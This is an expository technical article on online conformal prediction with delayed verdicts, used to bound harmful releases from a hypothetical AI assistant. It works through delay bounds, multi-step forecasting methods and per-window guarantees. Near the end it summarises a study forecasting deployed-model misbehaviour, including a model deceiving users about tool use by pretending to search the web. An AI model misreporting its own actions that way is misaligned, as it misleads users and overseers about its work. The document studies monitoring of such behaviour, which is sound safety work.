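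Interleaving is popular in proofs because it turns any method for immediate feedback into one for delayed feedback. It loosens the bound less when the original bound grows with time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses it for a method whose regret (its excess loss over the best fixed choice in hindsight) grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over a stream of length T. Splitting the stream into n equal chains and summing their bounds gives n^(1/3) times the original bound, or about 2.2 times for a delay of 10. The bound for adaptive conformal inference is a fixed number of errors regardless of the stream's length, so splitting the stream ten ways multiplies the bound by ten.

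### Three million unjudged outputs

Suppose that every output of the assistant does get a verdict, but three days late. (Reviewers actually see only 0.2% of outputs, and missing verdicts are a separate problem.) Then h is 3,000,000, and with a step size of 0.01 the bound becomes

harmful releases ≤ 0.001 × T + 100 + 3,000,000.

The learning term of 100 now hardly matters. The delay term, 3,000,000/T, falls to 0.001 only after 3 billion outputs, which takes 3,000 days, or about eight years. At that point, the guaranteed rate is still 0.2%, double the target. Reducing the delay term to a tenth of the target would take 82 years.

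Interleaving would be unworkable here. It would need three million chains, each handling one output every three days and each with its own allowance of 100 harmful releases. The learning term alone would take about 820 years to fall to 0.001. A chain would also need 999 further outputs to offset a single harmful release, which would take more than eight years.

Wang and Hyndman note that for a fixed horizon the delay affects the finite-sample bound but not long-run calibration. Wang and Simeone state the condition as a maximum delay that grows more slowly than T. A growing service may not meet this condition, because the delay here is measured in outputs and so rises with traffic. If the assistant's traffic doubled every year and reviews still took three days, the unjudged outputs would settle at about 0.57% of all outputs ever produced, and the delay term would never fall below nearly six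 times the target.

#### Daily batches

The delay term is the ratio of the delay to the total running time, so measuring both in days instead of outputs doesn't change it. If the operator treats each day as one step, with the loss equal to the share of that day's outputs that were harmful and released, the delay falls from three million steps to three. But T then counts days too, so 3/T still takes 3,000 days to reach 0.001.

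Batching can lengthen the delay slightly. Monday's last output gets its verdict late on Thursday, so a rule that waits for Monday's complete batch cannot use it until Friday. The delay is then four steps, which raises the eight years to eleven.

#### Faster verdicts

The delay term in the proof depends on how many verdicts are pending at the same time, so a few slow reviews have little effect if most are fast. Suppose 99% of verdicts arrived within an hour and the remaining 1% took three days. About 71,000 verdicts would be pending at any time, and the delay term would fall to 0.001 after 71 days. Withheld outputs don't add to the count, because they need no verdict.

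Wang and Simeone obtain a bound that depends on the mean delay instead of the maximum, for a version of the rule that can track only a limited number of pending verdicts. The bound requires delays to be independent draws from a known distribution. It also includes a constant that grows as the target shrinks, from about 13 for a 10% target to about 1,360 for a 0.1% target, which could cancel the benefit for a rare harm. Independence is also doubtful if difficult cases take longer to review or backlogs build up. In an image-classification test with a 2% target, their design for independent delays drifted towards twice the target when long delays came in clusters, while their design for arbitrary delays stayed close to the target.

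#### A ceiling on the raw harm rate

The worst case behind the three million is extreme, since it requires every output for three days to be harmful. Suppose the operator is willing to assume that at most 1% of the outputs in any three-day stretch are harmful before filtering. Then at most 30,000 harmful releases can be pending, and the threshold cannot fall more than 30,000 steps below 0. The bound becomes

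harmful releases ≤ 0.001 × T + 100 + 30,000,

and the delay term reaches 0.001 after 30 days instead of eight years. It falls to a tenth of the target after 300 days.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on an assumption about future traffic, which the online rule was meant to avoid. A new jailbreak could push the true maximum above the assumed ceiling. The guarantee would then weaken gradually. If the true maximum is 3%, for example, the delay term is three times as large.

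An assumption about the data doesn't always buy a smaller delay term. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, study a forecaster whose most cautious setting can still miss, such as one that calibrates forecasts of Tokyo share returns on American shares that have already traded. They assume that this setting misses less often than the target by some margin, and that feedback goes missing purely at random. If all feedback arrives but is up to D steps late, the average miss probability can exceed the target by at most

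(α + Dγ(1 − α) + γ/(8ζ))/(γT),

where ζ is the margin. With a step size of 0.01, a 10% target and a margin close to 10%, the numerator is about 0.12 for D = 1 and 0.16 for D = 5. The part due to delay is D(1 − α)/T, just as in the bounds that assume nothing about the data. Their assumption makes up for the lack of a setting with zero loss. That could help with an AI agent whose actions nobody can withhold completely, but it leaves the cost of waiting as it was.

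#### What an attack would look like

The average doesn't show how the delayed rule would behave from day to day. Suppose the threshold is at 1 when a jailbreak starts to cause 10,000 harmful outputs a day. No verdicts on these outputs arrive for three days, so the threshold doesn't fall and the assistant releases all 30,000. Once the verdicts begin to arrive, the threshold falls below 0 within about 16 minutes, and it keeps falling for three more days as the rest come in. Each harmful release uses up the quota for 1,000 outputs, so the assistant must withhold everything until about day 30.

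If the jailbreak still works by then, the cycle repeats, and the assistant releases outputs for three days and withholds them for 27. The long-run rate of harmful outputs is 0.1%, as promised. With immediate verdicts, the assistant would also have had to withhold most of its outputs, but the threshold would have stayed near the lowest harmful scores instead of swinging between extremes in month-long cycles.

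A smaller step size would damp the swings. With a step of 0.00001, three days of these verdicts would lower the threshold by only 0.27, and the assistant would withhold its highest-scoring outputs first. The learning term would rise to 100,000 harmful releases, which is still small compared with the delay term of three million. A step of 0.01 seemed sensible for this system when verdicts were immediate, but it seems much too large when they are three days late.

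### The error probability at a single time

The bounds so far hold for any data and concern only the average. El Halabi and Brandt also bound the miss probability at a single time, which requires a model of the data. They assume that a hidden environment governs the data and that the whole process, including the working level, is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. They also assume that exactly one working level in each environment gives the target miss probability, and that the miss probability changes smoothly with the level, at a rate of at most K.

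Let M_t be the miss probability at time t, given the current level and environment, and let D be the average distance that the ideal level moves during the delay. Then

E[(M_t − α)²] ≤ K(1 + γ)D/γ + Kγ/2.

A larger step γ reduces the first term, which comes from acting on old information, but increases the second, which comes from constant adjustment. The best compromise is γ = √(2D), the same square-root rule that Gibbs and Candès found for a delay of one step.

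The inequality gives a weak guarantee even when the ideal level moves very little. K must be at least 1, because the miss probability rises from 0 to 1 as the level rises from 0 to 1. Suppose K is 1 and the ideal level moves by only 0.0002 during the delay. The best step size is then 0.02 and the right side is about 0.02, which allows a typical deviation of 14 percentage points from the target. Guaranteeing a typical deviation of 0.1 points would require the ideal level to move by no more than about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The inequality also bounds only an average over the environments that the process visits, so it doesn't limit the deviation during the hour in which a particular jailbreak appears.

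This bound is mainly useful qualitatively. In it, the damage from a delay depends on how much conditions change before the verdict arrives, and the number of steps matters only through its effect on that change. A ten-step delay may therefore be anything from harmless to ruinous, depending on how fast conditions change.

### The delay-to-memory ratio

To put delays in different processes on one scale, El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay, which they write as τ, by the memory length L of the process:

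r = τ/L.

The simplest case is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each forecast error equals φ times the previous error plus fresh noise. Errors k steps apart have correlation φ^k, which equals e^(−k/L) with memory length L = −1/log φ. The correlation that remains when feedback arrives is therefore e^(−r), where r is the delay divided by L. For φ = 0.95, L is 19.5 steps. A delay of 10 steps (r = 0.51) leaves a correlation of 0.60, and a delay of 40 steps (r = 2.05) leaves 0.13.

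El Halabi and Brandt tested the ratio on simulated forecast errors, with no underlying forecasting model. Most runs had 7,000 steps, a 10% target and ten random seeds. They tried delays from 1 to 40 and nine step sizes from 0.001 to 0.16. Their main measure was the interval score, where lower is better. It is the width of the prediction interval plus, after a miss, 20 times the distance from the interval to the outcome. For each setting they picked a step size with a near-minimal score, preferring one with at least 89% coverage. They picked it on the same simulated data they used for evaluation, so the results show what a well-tuned rule can do, and an operator would probably do worse.

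When errors were independent, the delay didn't affect the score, which rose from about 4.15 with the smallest step to 4.43 with a step of 0.128. Old errors contain no information about new ones in this case, so it doesn't matter when the verdicts arrive, and larger steps only add noise.

El Halabi and Brandt plotted the scores for AR(1) errors against the raw delay and against the ratio r. At similar positions on the axis, scores for different values of φ were 79% less scattered with r than with the raw delay. When r was below about 1, the method generally scored better than on independent errors because it could exploit the remaining correlation. At φ = 0.99 with a delay of one step, the score was about 2.3. Part of that gain came from missing too often, since coverage in that region was only 83% to 86% against a target of 90%. When r was above about 1, the advantage disappeared, and for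 strongly persistent errors the score was worse than on independent errors.

The best step size changed at about the same point. It was large when r was far below 1 and fell sharply as r approached 1, often to the smallest value on the grid. This supports using a small step size for the assistant if waves of harmful requests are short compared with the three-day delay.

The ratio r predicted local failures less well. For a given φ, the worst error rate over any 100 or 250 consecutive steps generally moved further from the target as r grew. But more persistent processes had larger local errors at the same r, so r alone was not enough to predict how bad the worst stretch would be.

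#### Volatility and switching regimes

The second family of simulations used the GARCH model from finance, in which the size of the errors persists but their sign is unpredictable. Here the memory length describes how quickly the correlation between squared errors fades. Replacing the raw delay with r reduced the scatter by 46%, and there was no clear change at r = 1. For the most persistent process, the score rose from 3.86 at a delay of 1 to 4.59 at a delay of 40. It passed the independent baseline between delays of 5 and 10, when r was at or below 0.1.

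The ratio r was a better guide to when to rescale intervals by the current volatility. Rescaling generally helped while r was below 1, but it worsened results in the most persistent process once r reached about 1. When El Halabi and Brandt supplied the true volatility at the target time, which no real forecaster has, rescaling improved the score by about 20% when r was about 3. The harm therefore came from using out-of-date volatility, and a good volatility forecast could recover some of the loss.

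The third family switched at random between two regimes, which is the closest of these simulations to a jailbreak that spreads and then dies out. Using the ratio reduced the scatter least in this family, by 9% when the regimes differed in their mean error, 27% when they differed in variance and 10% when they differed in both. The ratio did predict how often feedback came from the wrong regime. If the process spends half its time in each regime, the regime at the target time differs from the regime at forecast time with probability ½(1 − e^(−r)).

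The same formula gives a rough idea of how useful three-day-old verdicts are to the assistant. If attacks switched on and off with a memory length of one day, r would be 3, and a verdict would describe the wrong regime 48% of the time, almost as often as a random guess would. With a memory length of 30 days, that would fall to 5%. These figures are only an analogy, because real attacks need not be on half the time and none of the simulations used a rare yes-or-no harm.

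#### Abrupt shifts

A sudden, permanent change has no memory length, so here El Halabi and Brandt measured recovery directly. They ran 800 steps under normal conditions, 800 after a shift, and 800 after conditions returned to normal. Some shifts moved the mean error by 0.5 to 4 standard deviations, and others multiplied the standard deviation by 1.5 to 8. They defined recovery time as the number of steps for which coverage, measured over the preceding 100 steps, stayed below 89%.

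Longer delays generally made the drop in coverage deeper, but not always longer. After the largest shift in the mean, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 steps with a delay of 40. After the largest change in spread, it took 165 and 143 steps at the same delays. This is probably because El Halabi and Brandt selected larger step sizes at the longest delays, which produced stronger corrections once the feedback arrived. They could do this because they knew how the whole simulation turned out. An operator has to choose the step size before an attack, and a small step that works well in a quiet period with late verdicts works poorly after a sudden, lasting shift.

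## What does modelling autocorrelated forecast errors add?

Modelling autocorrelated errors can narrow the bands around a forecast, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee comes from counting past misses and correcting for them, so it holds even if the error model is wrong. Autocorrelation matters most when the operator forecasts the rate of harmful outputs several days ahead, which is a different task from deciding whether to release a single output.

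### Forecasting a day's harmful outputs

On Monday night, the operator of the hypothetical assistant wants to know how many harmful outputs will reach users on Thursday, perhaps to decide how many incident staff to schedule. A forecasting model predicts 1,000. The operator adds a margin of 235 and plans for at most 1,235.

Here, an error is a day on which the actual number exceeds the upper bound, and the target α is the share of such days the operator will accept. Let α be 5%, or one day in 20. Suppose a judge model labels every output by midnight, so the whole delay comes from the forecast. Monday's forecast for Thursday has a horizon h of three days, and nobody can tell whether it was an error until Thursday is over.

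### Why errors three days ahead overlap

Let y_t be the gap between day t's harmful releases and their usual level, in hundreds of outputs. Suppose it follows an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.8:

y_{t+1} = 0.8y_t + ε_{t+1}.

The innovation ε is the part of each day's number that nobody could have predicted the day before. Innovations are independent and have a variance of 1. The best forecast for three days ahead is 0.8³ × y_t, and its error comes from the three innovations in between:

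e_{t+3|t} = ε_{t+3} + 0.8ε_{t+2} + 0.64ε_{t+1}.

Its variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 = 2.05, so the standard deviation is 1.43, or 143 outputs. If the innovations are normally distributed, a margin of 235 outputs gives the 5% error rate.

The forecast made a day later has the error ε_{t+4} + 0.8ε_{t+3} + 0.64ε_{t+2}, which contains two of the same innovations.

| Forecast made on | Forecast for | Days whose innovations enter the error | Correlation with the first error |
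|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | 1 |
| Tuesday | Friday | Wednesday, Thursday, Friday | 0.64 |
| Wednesday | Saturday | Thursday, Friday, Saturday | 0.31 |
| Thursday | Sunday | Friday, Saturday, Sunday | 0 |

The covariance of the first two errors is 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 1.312, and dividing by the variance, 2.05, gives a correlation of 0.64. Errors two days apart share only Thursday's innovation, so their covariance is 0.64 and their correlation is 0.31. Errors three days apart share no innovations.

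Misses therefore come in clusters. Suppose a new jailbreak unexpectedly adds 300 harmful outputs on Wednesday, which raises the forecast error by 300 that day, 240 on Thursday and 192 on Friday. With a margin of 235, the jailbreak alone is enough to cause misses on both Wednesday and Thursday. In the normal model, the day after a miss has about a one-in-three chance of also being a miss, compared with one in 20 for an ordinary day.

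Statisticians call a weighted sum of the current innovation and the previous q innovations a moving average of order q, or MA(q). The three-step errors are MA(2), and in general the errors of optimal h-step forecasts are MA(h−1), a standard result for stationary processes. Wang and Hyndman extend this result to autoregressive processes that change over time and may depend nonlinearly on their own past. For these processes, the error is a weighted sum of h innovations plus a remainder, which is zero if the process is linear. For a fixed horizon and under smoothness conditions, the remainder shrinks with the square of the innovations' size.

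This holds even if the process is unstable. If a jailbreak's use doubles every day, the coefficient is 2 and the three-step error is ε_{t+3} + 2ε_{t+2} + 4ε_{t+1}, which is still MA(2), though its variance is 21 instead of 2.05.

A second result is that each error is approximately a new innovation plus a weighted sum of the shorter-horizon errors from the same forecast date. This is exact in the AR(1) example, where e_{t+3|t} = ε_{t+3} + 0.8e_{t+2|t}. Both results assume the forecaster already knows the future values of outside predictors, such as the number of requests.

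### Multi-step PID control

Wang and Hyndman build their method in two stages. The first extends conformal PID control to several horizons, with a separate margin for each. For a forecast made at time t, the margin is

q_{t+h|t} = q^P_{t+h|t} + r_t(E_t) + ŝ_{t+h|t}.

The first term tracks the quantile. It follows the usual update, using the newest error indicator available:

q^P_{t+h|t} = q^P_{t+h−1|t−1} + η(err_{t|t−h} − α).

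Here err_{t|t−h} is 1 if day t's number exceeded the bound set h days earlier. With a step size of 20 outputs and a 5% target, an error raises the margin by 19 outputs and a day without one lowers it by 1.

The second term is the integration term. E_t is the sum of (err − α) over all forecasts with known outcomes, and the function r_t turns this excess of errors into an addition to the margin. Wang and Hyndman use a tangent curve for r_t, so the addition becomes infinite once the excess reaches a limit.

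The third term, the scorecast, predicts the next score. For an upper bound, the score is the actual number minus the forecast. In multi-step PID, a simple forecasting method called a Theta model predicts the next score from past scores at the same horizon. If forecasts have recently been about 50 too low, the scorecast can add about 50 to the margin before more errors occur.

The method runs separately for the upper and lower limits of a two-sided band. An operator worried about harm needs only the upper limit.

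### What AcMCP changes

Autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP) keeps the first two terms and replaces the scorecast with the average of two predictions of the next forecast error. One comes from an MA(h−1) model fitted to past errors at the same horizon, and the other comes from a linear regression of h-step errors on the shorter-horizon errors from the same forecast date.

In the AR(1) example, the regression coefficient would be about 0.8. If the method predicted that the forecast for tomorrow was 50 too low, it would predict that the forecast for the day after was 40 too low and the one for the third day 32 too low. The regression uses predicted shorter-horizon errors because the actual ones aren't available on the day of the forecast.

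Modelling autocorrelated forecast errors has limited benefit, because an optimal forecast leaves no predictable error. On Monday night, the latest known error of a three-day-ahead forecast is Monday's, which contains the innovations of Saturday, Sunday and Monday. Thursday's error will contain those of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The two errors share no innovations, so an MA(2) model's prediction three steps ahead is just the average error. The regression's inputs are predictions with the same limitation. AcMCP's scorecast should therefore mainly correct forecasts that are persistently too high or too low.

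Forecast errors are more predictable when they last longer. In the simulations by El Halabi and Brandt, the forecast errors followed an AR(1) process. With a coefficient of 0.8, errors three days apart would have a correlation of 0.51. An autoregressive scorecast could exploit that correlation, but an MA(2) model could not, because it treats errors more than two days apart as uncorrelated.

### Why a wrong error model doesn't break the guarantee

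After n forecasts with known outcomes, Wang and Hyndman's main bound for one side of the band is

|share of errors − α| ≤ (c·g(n) + h)/n.

The h/n part comes from the delay, as it did for release thresholds. The c·g(n)/n part depends on how large the excess of errors can grow before the integration term forces a correction. The bound holds under three conditions.

- The tracking term and the scorecast must use only past information, and their sum must be finite.
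- The actual score must differ from that sum by less than some b, which may be infinite.
- Once the excess of errors reaches c·g(n), the integration term must add at least b to the margin. When errors fall short of the target by the same amount, it must subtract at least b. The function g must never decrease, and it must grow more slowly than n.

As in one-step PID control, the scorecast need not be accurate for the error bound to hold. Let q̂ be the tracking term plus the scorecast. An error occurs when s − q̂ exceeds the integration term r_t(E_t), where s is the score, so the error model affects only the left side of this comparison. If the excess E_t gets large enough, the integration term is at least b, and an error is impossible because s − q̂ is below b. The delay adds at most h errors, as before.

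If the scorecast wrongly predicts that every forecast will be 500 too high, it subtracts 500 from the margin, and nearly every day becomes an error. The excess grows by 0.95 a day until the other two terms have added back about 500. If the scorecast is wrong in the other direction, the band is too wide until the same feedback shrinks it. A bad error model can therefore cause many errors or make the band much too wide for a while, but it can't change the long-run error rate.

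*conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026), a paper on the R package that implements these methods, lists the same long-run guarantee for AcMCP and multi-step PID. It describes AcMCP's adjustment as a way to improve efficiency, not as a stronger form of coverage.

With h = 3, the delay term is 0.8 percentage points after a year, which is small relative to the 5% target here but would be eight times a target of 0.1%.

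The other term can be much larger. The tangent curve reaches infinity when the excess is proportional to n/log n, so c·g(n)/n shrinks only as fast as 1/log n. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard formula for the curve's main constant in one-step PID control. With that formula, the term is about 12 percentage points after 1,000 days, so the guarantee would allow errors on about 17.7% of days against a target of 5%. In experiments, coverage is usually much closer to the target, mostly because the tracking term corrects errors long before the integration term is needed.

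For a two-sided band, the corresponding bound is twice as large. It guarantees long-run coverage of at least the target, and exactly the target only if the lower limit rarely exceeds the upper one.

### Four tests of AcMCP

Wang and Hyndman tested AcMCP on two simulated processes and two real data sets, with a target of 90% coverage and a 5% error rate on each side. They compared it with multi-step PID, with and without a scorecast. Other benchmarks included multi-step split conformal prediction, which takes a quantile of recent errors at each horizon, and a multi-step version of ACI.

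The first simulation had 5,000 points from a linear process in which each value depended on the previous two. A correctly specified model, refitted on 500 points, forecast up to three steps ahead. AcMCP and multi-step PID both stayed close to 90% coverage over windows of 500 points, while the other methods deviated more. AcMCP's bands were narrower than multi-step PID's, and the difference was larger at longer horizons. But in a plotted stretch of 500 points, AcMCP's bands mostly overlapped those of the version with no scorecast. We'd expect this overlap if a good forecaster leaves little for a scorecast to predict, and it suggests that part of the gain over multi-step PID came from avoiding the noise of the Theta model.

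AcMCP's mean widths at the three horizons were 3.55, 4.68 and 4.86. If the forecaster knew the process exactly and the innovations were normal, fixed bands of width 3.29, 4.21 and 4.24 would be enough for 90% coverage. AcMCP's bands were 8% to 15% wider than these, but their coverage was steadier than chance alone would make it. Over windows of 500 points, one-step coverage stayed between 89.4% and 90.8%, whereas independent errors would give a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. This fits the finding by Gui, Barber and Ma that tight control of the error count has a drawback when the data are stable.

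The second simulation used 2,000 points from a nonlinear process and a small neural network as the forecaster. AcMCP generally gave narrower bands than multi-step PID two steps ahead but wider ones three steps ahead. Uncertainty should usually grow with the horizon, so the three-step band should usually be wider than the two-step band. This was true 53.41% of the time for AcMCP and 38.08% of the time for multi-step PID. Both methods had steadier coverage than the other benchmarks, but their bands were wider and more variable.

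The strongest result came from forecasting daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, from 2012 to 2014. The forecaster used temperature and working days to predict demand up to seven days ahead, with two years of training data and 100 days of calibration data. AcMCP's bands were narrower on average than multi-step PID's at every horizon, by 18.94% at three days and 22.29% at seven. They were also narrower than those of the version with no scorecast, at similar coverage, so the error model helped here. Coverage for split conformal prediction and multi-step ACI fell below the target in many windows after September 2014, which AcMCP largely avoided.

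The last data set was monthly spending on eating out in Victoria from 1982 to 2019, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead and a test period of 153 months. AcMCP's bands were narrower than those of multi-step PID at all 12 horizons. Split conformal prediction and multi-step ACI covered too few outcomes from eight months onwards. AcMCP's coverage varied less across horizons than theirs, but its bands were wider.

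All four tests gave the forecaster the true future values of any outside predictors. Wang and Hyndman ran a separate simulation in which the forecaster had to forecast its one predictor as well. Coverage stayed at about 90%, but the three-step-ahead bands widened by 8% when the predictor varied little and by 97% when it varied a lot. An operator whose forecast depends on next week's traffic or the launch of a new feature would also get wider bands.

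### A tuned benchmark and two outside comparisons

Multi-step ACI had used a step size of 0.005 in these tests, which may have been too small, so Wang and Hyndman tried larger ones, up to 0.5. For each data set they chose the smallest step that made one-step coverage at least as steady as AcMCP's. Choosing it on the test data favours ACI. The selected steps were 7 to 13 times the original.

| Data and horizon | Coverage, tuned ACI | Coverage, AcMCP | Mean width, tuned ACI | Mean width, AcMCP |
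|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear simulation, 3 steps | 89.99% | 90.02% | 5.32 | 4.86 |
| Nonlinear simulation, 3 steps | 89.96% | 90.06% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Electricity, 2 days | 90.62% | 90.23% | 37.87 | 30.72 |
| Electricity, 7 days | 90.24% | 89.84% | 50.81 | 47.45 |
| Eating out, 6 months | 91.61% | 90.91% | 135.21 | 178.17 |
| Eating out, 7 months | 88.65% | 86.52% | 140.76 | 186.58 |
| Eating out, 11 months | 85.71% | 88.72% | 163.92 | 233.80 |

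AcMCP was better on the linear simulation and had smaller mean widths at six of the seven electricity horizons. On the spending data, its bands were considerably wider from six months onwards. At seven months, tuned ACI had higher coverage and narrower bands, but from nine months onwards AcMCP's extra width brought its coverage closer to the target.

At seven days on the electricity data, tuned ACI had a larger mean width than AcMCP but a smaller median width, 35.81 compared with 47.98. Tuned ACI usually gave narrow bands but occasionally gave very wide ones. Depending on the data set and horizon, 12% to 89% of its bands would have been infinite on at least one side if Wang and Hyndman hadn't capped them.

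Independent results for AcMCP are less favourable. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting up to 12 months ahead with default settings. AcMCP met the 90% target, but it did significantly worse than split conformal prediction, ACI and the forecasting model's own intervals on the interval score, which penalises both width and the size of misses. Split conformal prediction came first in a larger follow-up test of those three. An operator should therefore always include split conformal prediction, which takes a quantile of past errors at each horizon, as a baseline.

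In the other outside comparison, *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025) tested AcMCP against their own method, O²CP, on five data sets. For cyclone tracks, AcMCP's regions averaged 2.79 in area, compared with 1.32 for the best version of O²CP. For weekly flu hospitalisations, AcMCP's average width was 16,479, compared with 9,906 for O²CP. AcMCP nearly matched O²CP on electricity demand (0.239 against 0.236) and weather (14.73 against 14.53). It seems to do better on long, regular series than on short or erratic ones, and harmful-output counts could easily be erratic.

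### Other ways to combine horizons

The simplest alternative ignores the links between forecast errors at different horizons. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) runs a separate copy of ACI for each horizon, with its own step size and target error rate. In an electricity demand example, a 10% target at every horizon gave an average interval width of 0.54 one hour ahead and 1.71 five hours ahead. Raising the five-hour target to 30% cut the five-hour width to 1.01. The operator of the assistant might likewise accept more errors in a rough forecast for next week than in tomorrow's.

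Hallberg Szabadváry applies the one-step ACI bound unchanged to each horizon, but Wang and Girolimetto say that the multi-step version has no established long-run guarantee. The one-step proof doesn't allow for errors from forecasts already issued. The argument for late verdicts should cover them, provided that levels below 0 give unlimited bands and levels above 1 give empty ones. The number of errors can then differ from the target number by at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + hγ)/γ, where α_1 is the starting level, h is the horizon and γ is the step size. With a starting level equal to the 10% target, a step size of 0.005 and a five-hour horizon, the limit is 185 errors, compared with 181 for one-step forecasts.

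Bellman conformal inference uses forecasts for several steps ahead to choose a band for the next step. At each step, it computes the sequence of bands over those steps that minimises their total width plus a penalty for expected errors above the target. It issues only the first band and repeats the calculation once the outcome is known. Each error raises the penalty, and if the penalty exceeds a set maximum, the method issues a band of unlimited width. As with AcMCP, the forecasts affect only the width, and the long-run guarantee comes from the feedback.

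Yang and colleagues found that this helped most when the original forecasts were badly calibrated. On Google search data, the method's bands had an average width of 4.79, compared with 6.35 for ACI and 7.94 for PID control, at similar coverage. For Amazon's share price volatility, where the original forecasts were well calibrated, ACI's finite bands were slightly narrower (6.50 compared with 6.75), but 8.85% of its bands were infinite. The method doesn't produce a band for Thursday on Monday night, so it could not replace AcMCP for the assistant.

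O²CP produces bands for every horizon. It first runs an ordinary online method, such as ACI, separately at each one. It then adjusts the working levels within a permitted range, selecting the combination expected to perform best based on how errors at different horizons have occurred together in similar past situations. If ACI's level is 0.10 and the range is 50%, O²CP can use any level from 0.05 to 0.15. The range shrinks to zero as the level approaches 0 or 1, so ACI's safeguards still apply and the long-run rate still converges.

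Li and colleagues also switched off the feedback in O²CP and kept only the choice across horizons. This barely changed performance on their measures, but it left the method without a guarantee. An operator might see no benefit from the feedback over a test period without severe surprises.

None of these guarantees covers a whole week at once. If each of seven daily bounds has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 35%. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) instead describes a region meant to contain the entire future path. A simple way to get one is to divide the 5% among the seven days, leaving about 0.7% for each, but this makes the bands much wider.

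### What the band promises about harm

The guarantee limits how often the number of harmful outputs exceeds its forecast bound, but not by how much. Suppose the bound is 1,235 on each of 1,000 days and the actual number exceeds it on 50 of them. The error rate is 5% whether those 50 days have 1,300 harmful outputs each or 100,000 each. The total excess over the bound is 3,250 in the first case and about 4.9 million in the second.

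Wang and Hyndman give a similar warning about electricity, where a few large shortfalls can be costly even if average coverage is good. They advise planners to check both how often exceedances occur and how large they are during periods of high demand. For the assistant, the equivalent period would be the days after a new jailbreak appears, when a larger excess is most likely.

In their implementation, the size of a miss does affect later bands, but this doesn't help with rare disasters. The step size is a tenth of the largest recent score. If the forecast is 1,000 and the actual number is 100,000, the step size becomes 9,900. The margin then jumps by 9,405 and falls by only 495 on each day without an error, so it takes 19 such days to return to its previous level. During that time the bound is too high to be useful for ordinary planning.

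Like the bands around harm scores, this band prevents harm only if the operator connects it to an action, such as lowering the release threshold whenever Thursday's upper bound exceeds 2,000. The forecast's guarantee would still hold under this intervention, but it would apply to forecast errors, not harmful outputs.

### Forecasts of harmful outputs in practice

No one seems to have published an application of AcMCP, or of any other multi-step conformal method, to harmful outputs. The closest work is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI researchers forecast, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and use a grader model to count misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same grader to real traffic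 and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

The study tracked 20 categories, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

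A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. It was better than the simulation in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked.

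These are single forecasts for a whole release, with no coverage guarantee. An operator could turn them into daily forecasts and add a conformal margin. Since the errors are multiplicative, the margin should probably multiply the forecast, so the score would be the logarithm of the ratio of the actual rate to the forecast. A factor of five would have put the upper bound for calculator hacking at 8.5 per 100,000. The actual rate was four times that bound but would have counted as a single error.

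Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates varied over time within a release, often by more than they changed between releases. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The variation is a reason to update the forecasts daily, but a two-month release allows only about 60 daily updates. With a three-day horizon, the delay term alone is then 5 percentage points, as large as the target. The operator should therefore keep the same running count of errors when a new model replaces the old one, which the guarantee allows.

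## Does a long-run guarantee protect a particular day, topic or group of users?

A long-run guarantee covers a particular day only if verdicts arrive quickly and the day contains many outputs. It doesn't cover a topic or a group of users, because low rates elsewhere can offset a very high rate of harmful releases in one small group. An operator can protect groups it names in advance, but this requires collecting more verdicts and withholding more outputs. Without strong assumptions, a system can protect every request only by withholding nearly everything.

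### Error rates over a short window

The long-run bound for adaptive conformal inference came from adding up its updates from the first step to the last. The same sum over any K consecutive steps, from a to b, gives

(err_a + … + err_b)/K − α = (α_a − α_{b+1})/(Kγ).

The error rate in a window therefore exceeds the target only if the working level falls during the window, and the excess equals the fall divided by Kγ.

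Opoku and Banahene give an example with a 10% target, a step size γ of 0.02 and a window of 120 steps. If the error rate in the window is 20%, there are 24 errors instead of 12, and the level falls by 12 × 0.02 = 0.24. With these settings the level never goes below −0.018, so it must have been at least 0.222 when the window began. A run of 61 steps without an error would raise it from 0.1 to 0.222. The method can make errors at twice the target rate for 120 steps because it made too few beforehand.

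The level cannot rise above 1.002 either, so it can fall by at most 1.02. The error rate over 120 steps can therefore exceed the target by at most 42.5 percentage points. A window would need 5,100 steps to reduce that limit to one point.

### Harmful releases in an hour, a day or a week

For the clipped release threshold, adding the updates over a window gives

L_a + … + L_b − αK ≤ (λ_a − λ_{b+1})/η ≤ (1 + η)/η.

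The last step holds because the threshold is at most 1 when the window starts and never falls below −η. With a step size of 0.01, the excess in any window is at most 101 harmful releases, whatever happened before it.

With a delay of h outputs, the threshold can fall to −hη, so the largest excess rises to 1/η + h. With the assistant's three-day delay, the excess can reach 3,000,100 harmful releases.

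| Window | Outputs | Harmful releases at the target rate | Most possible, immediate verdicts | Most possible, three-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 694 | 0.7 | 101 | 694 (all) |
| Hour | 41,667 | 42 | 142 | 41,667 (all) |
| Day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,101 | 1,000,000 (all) |
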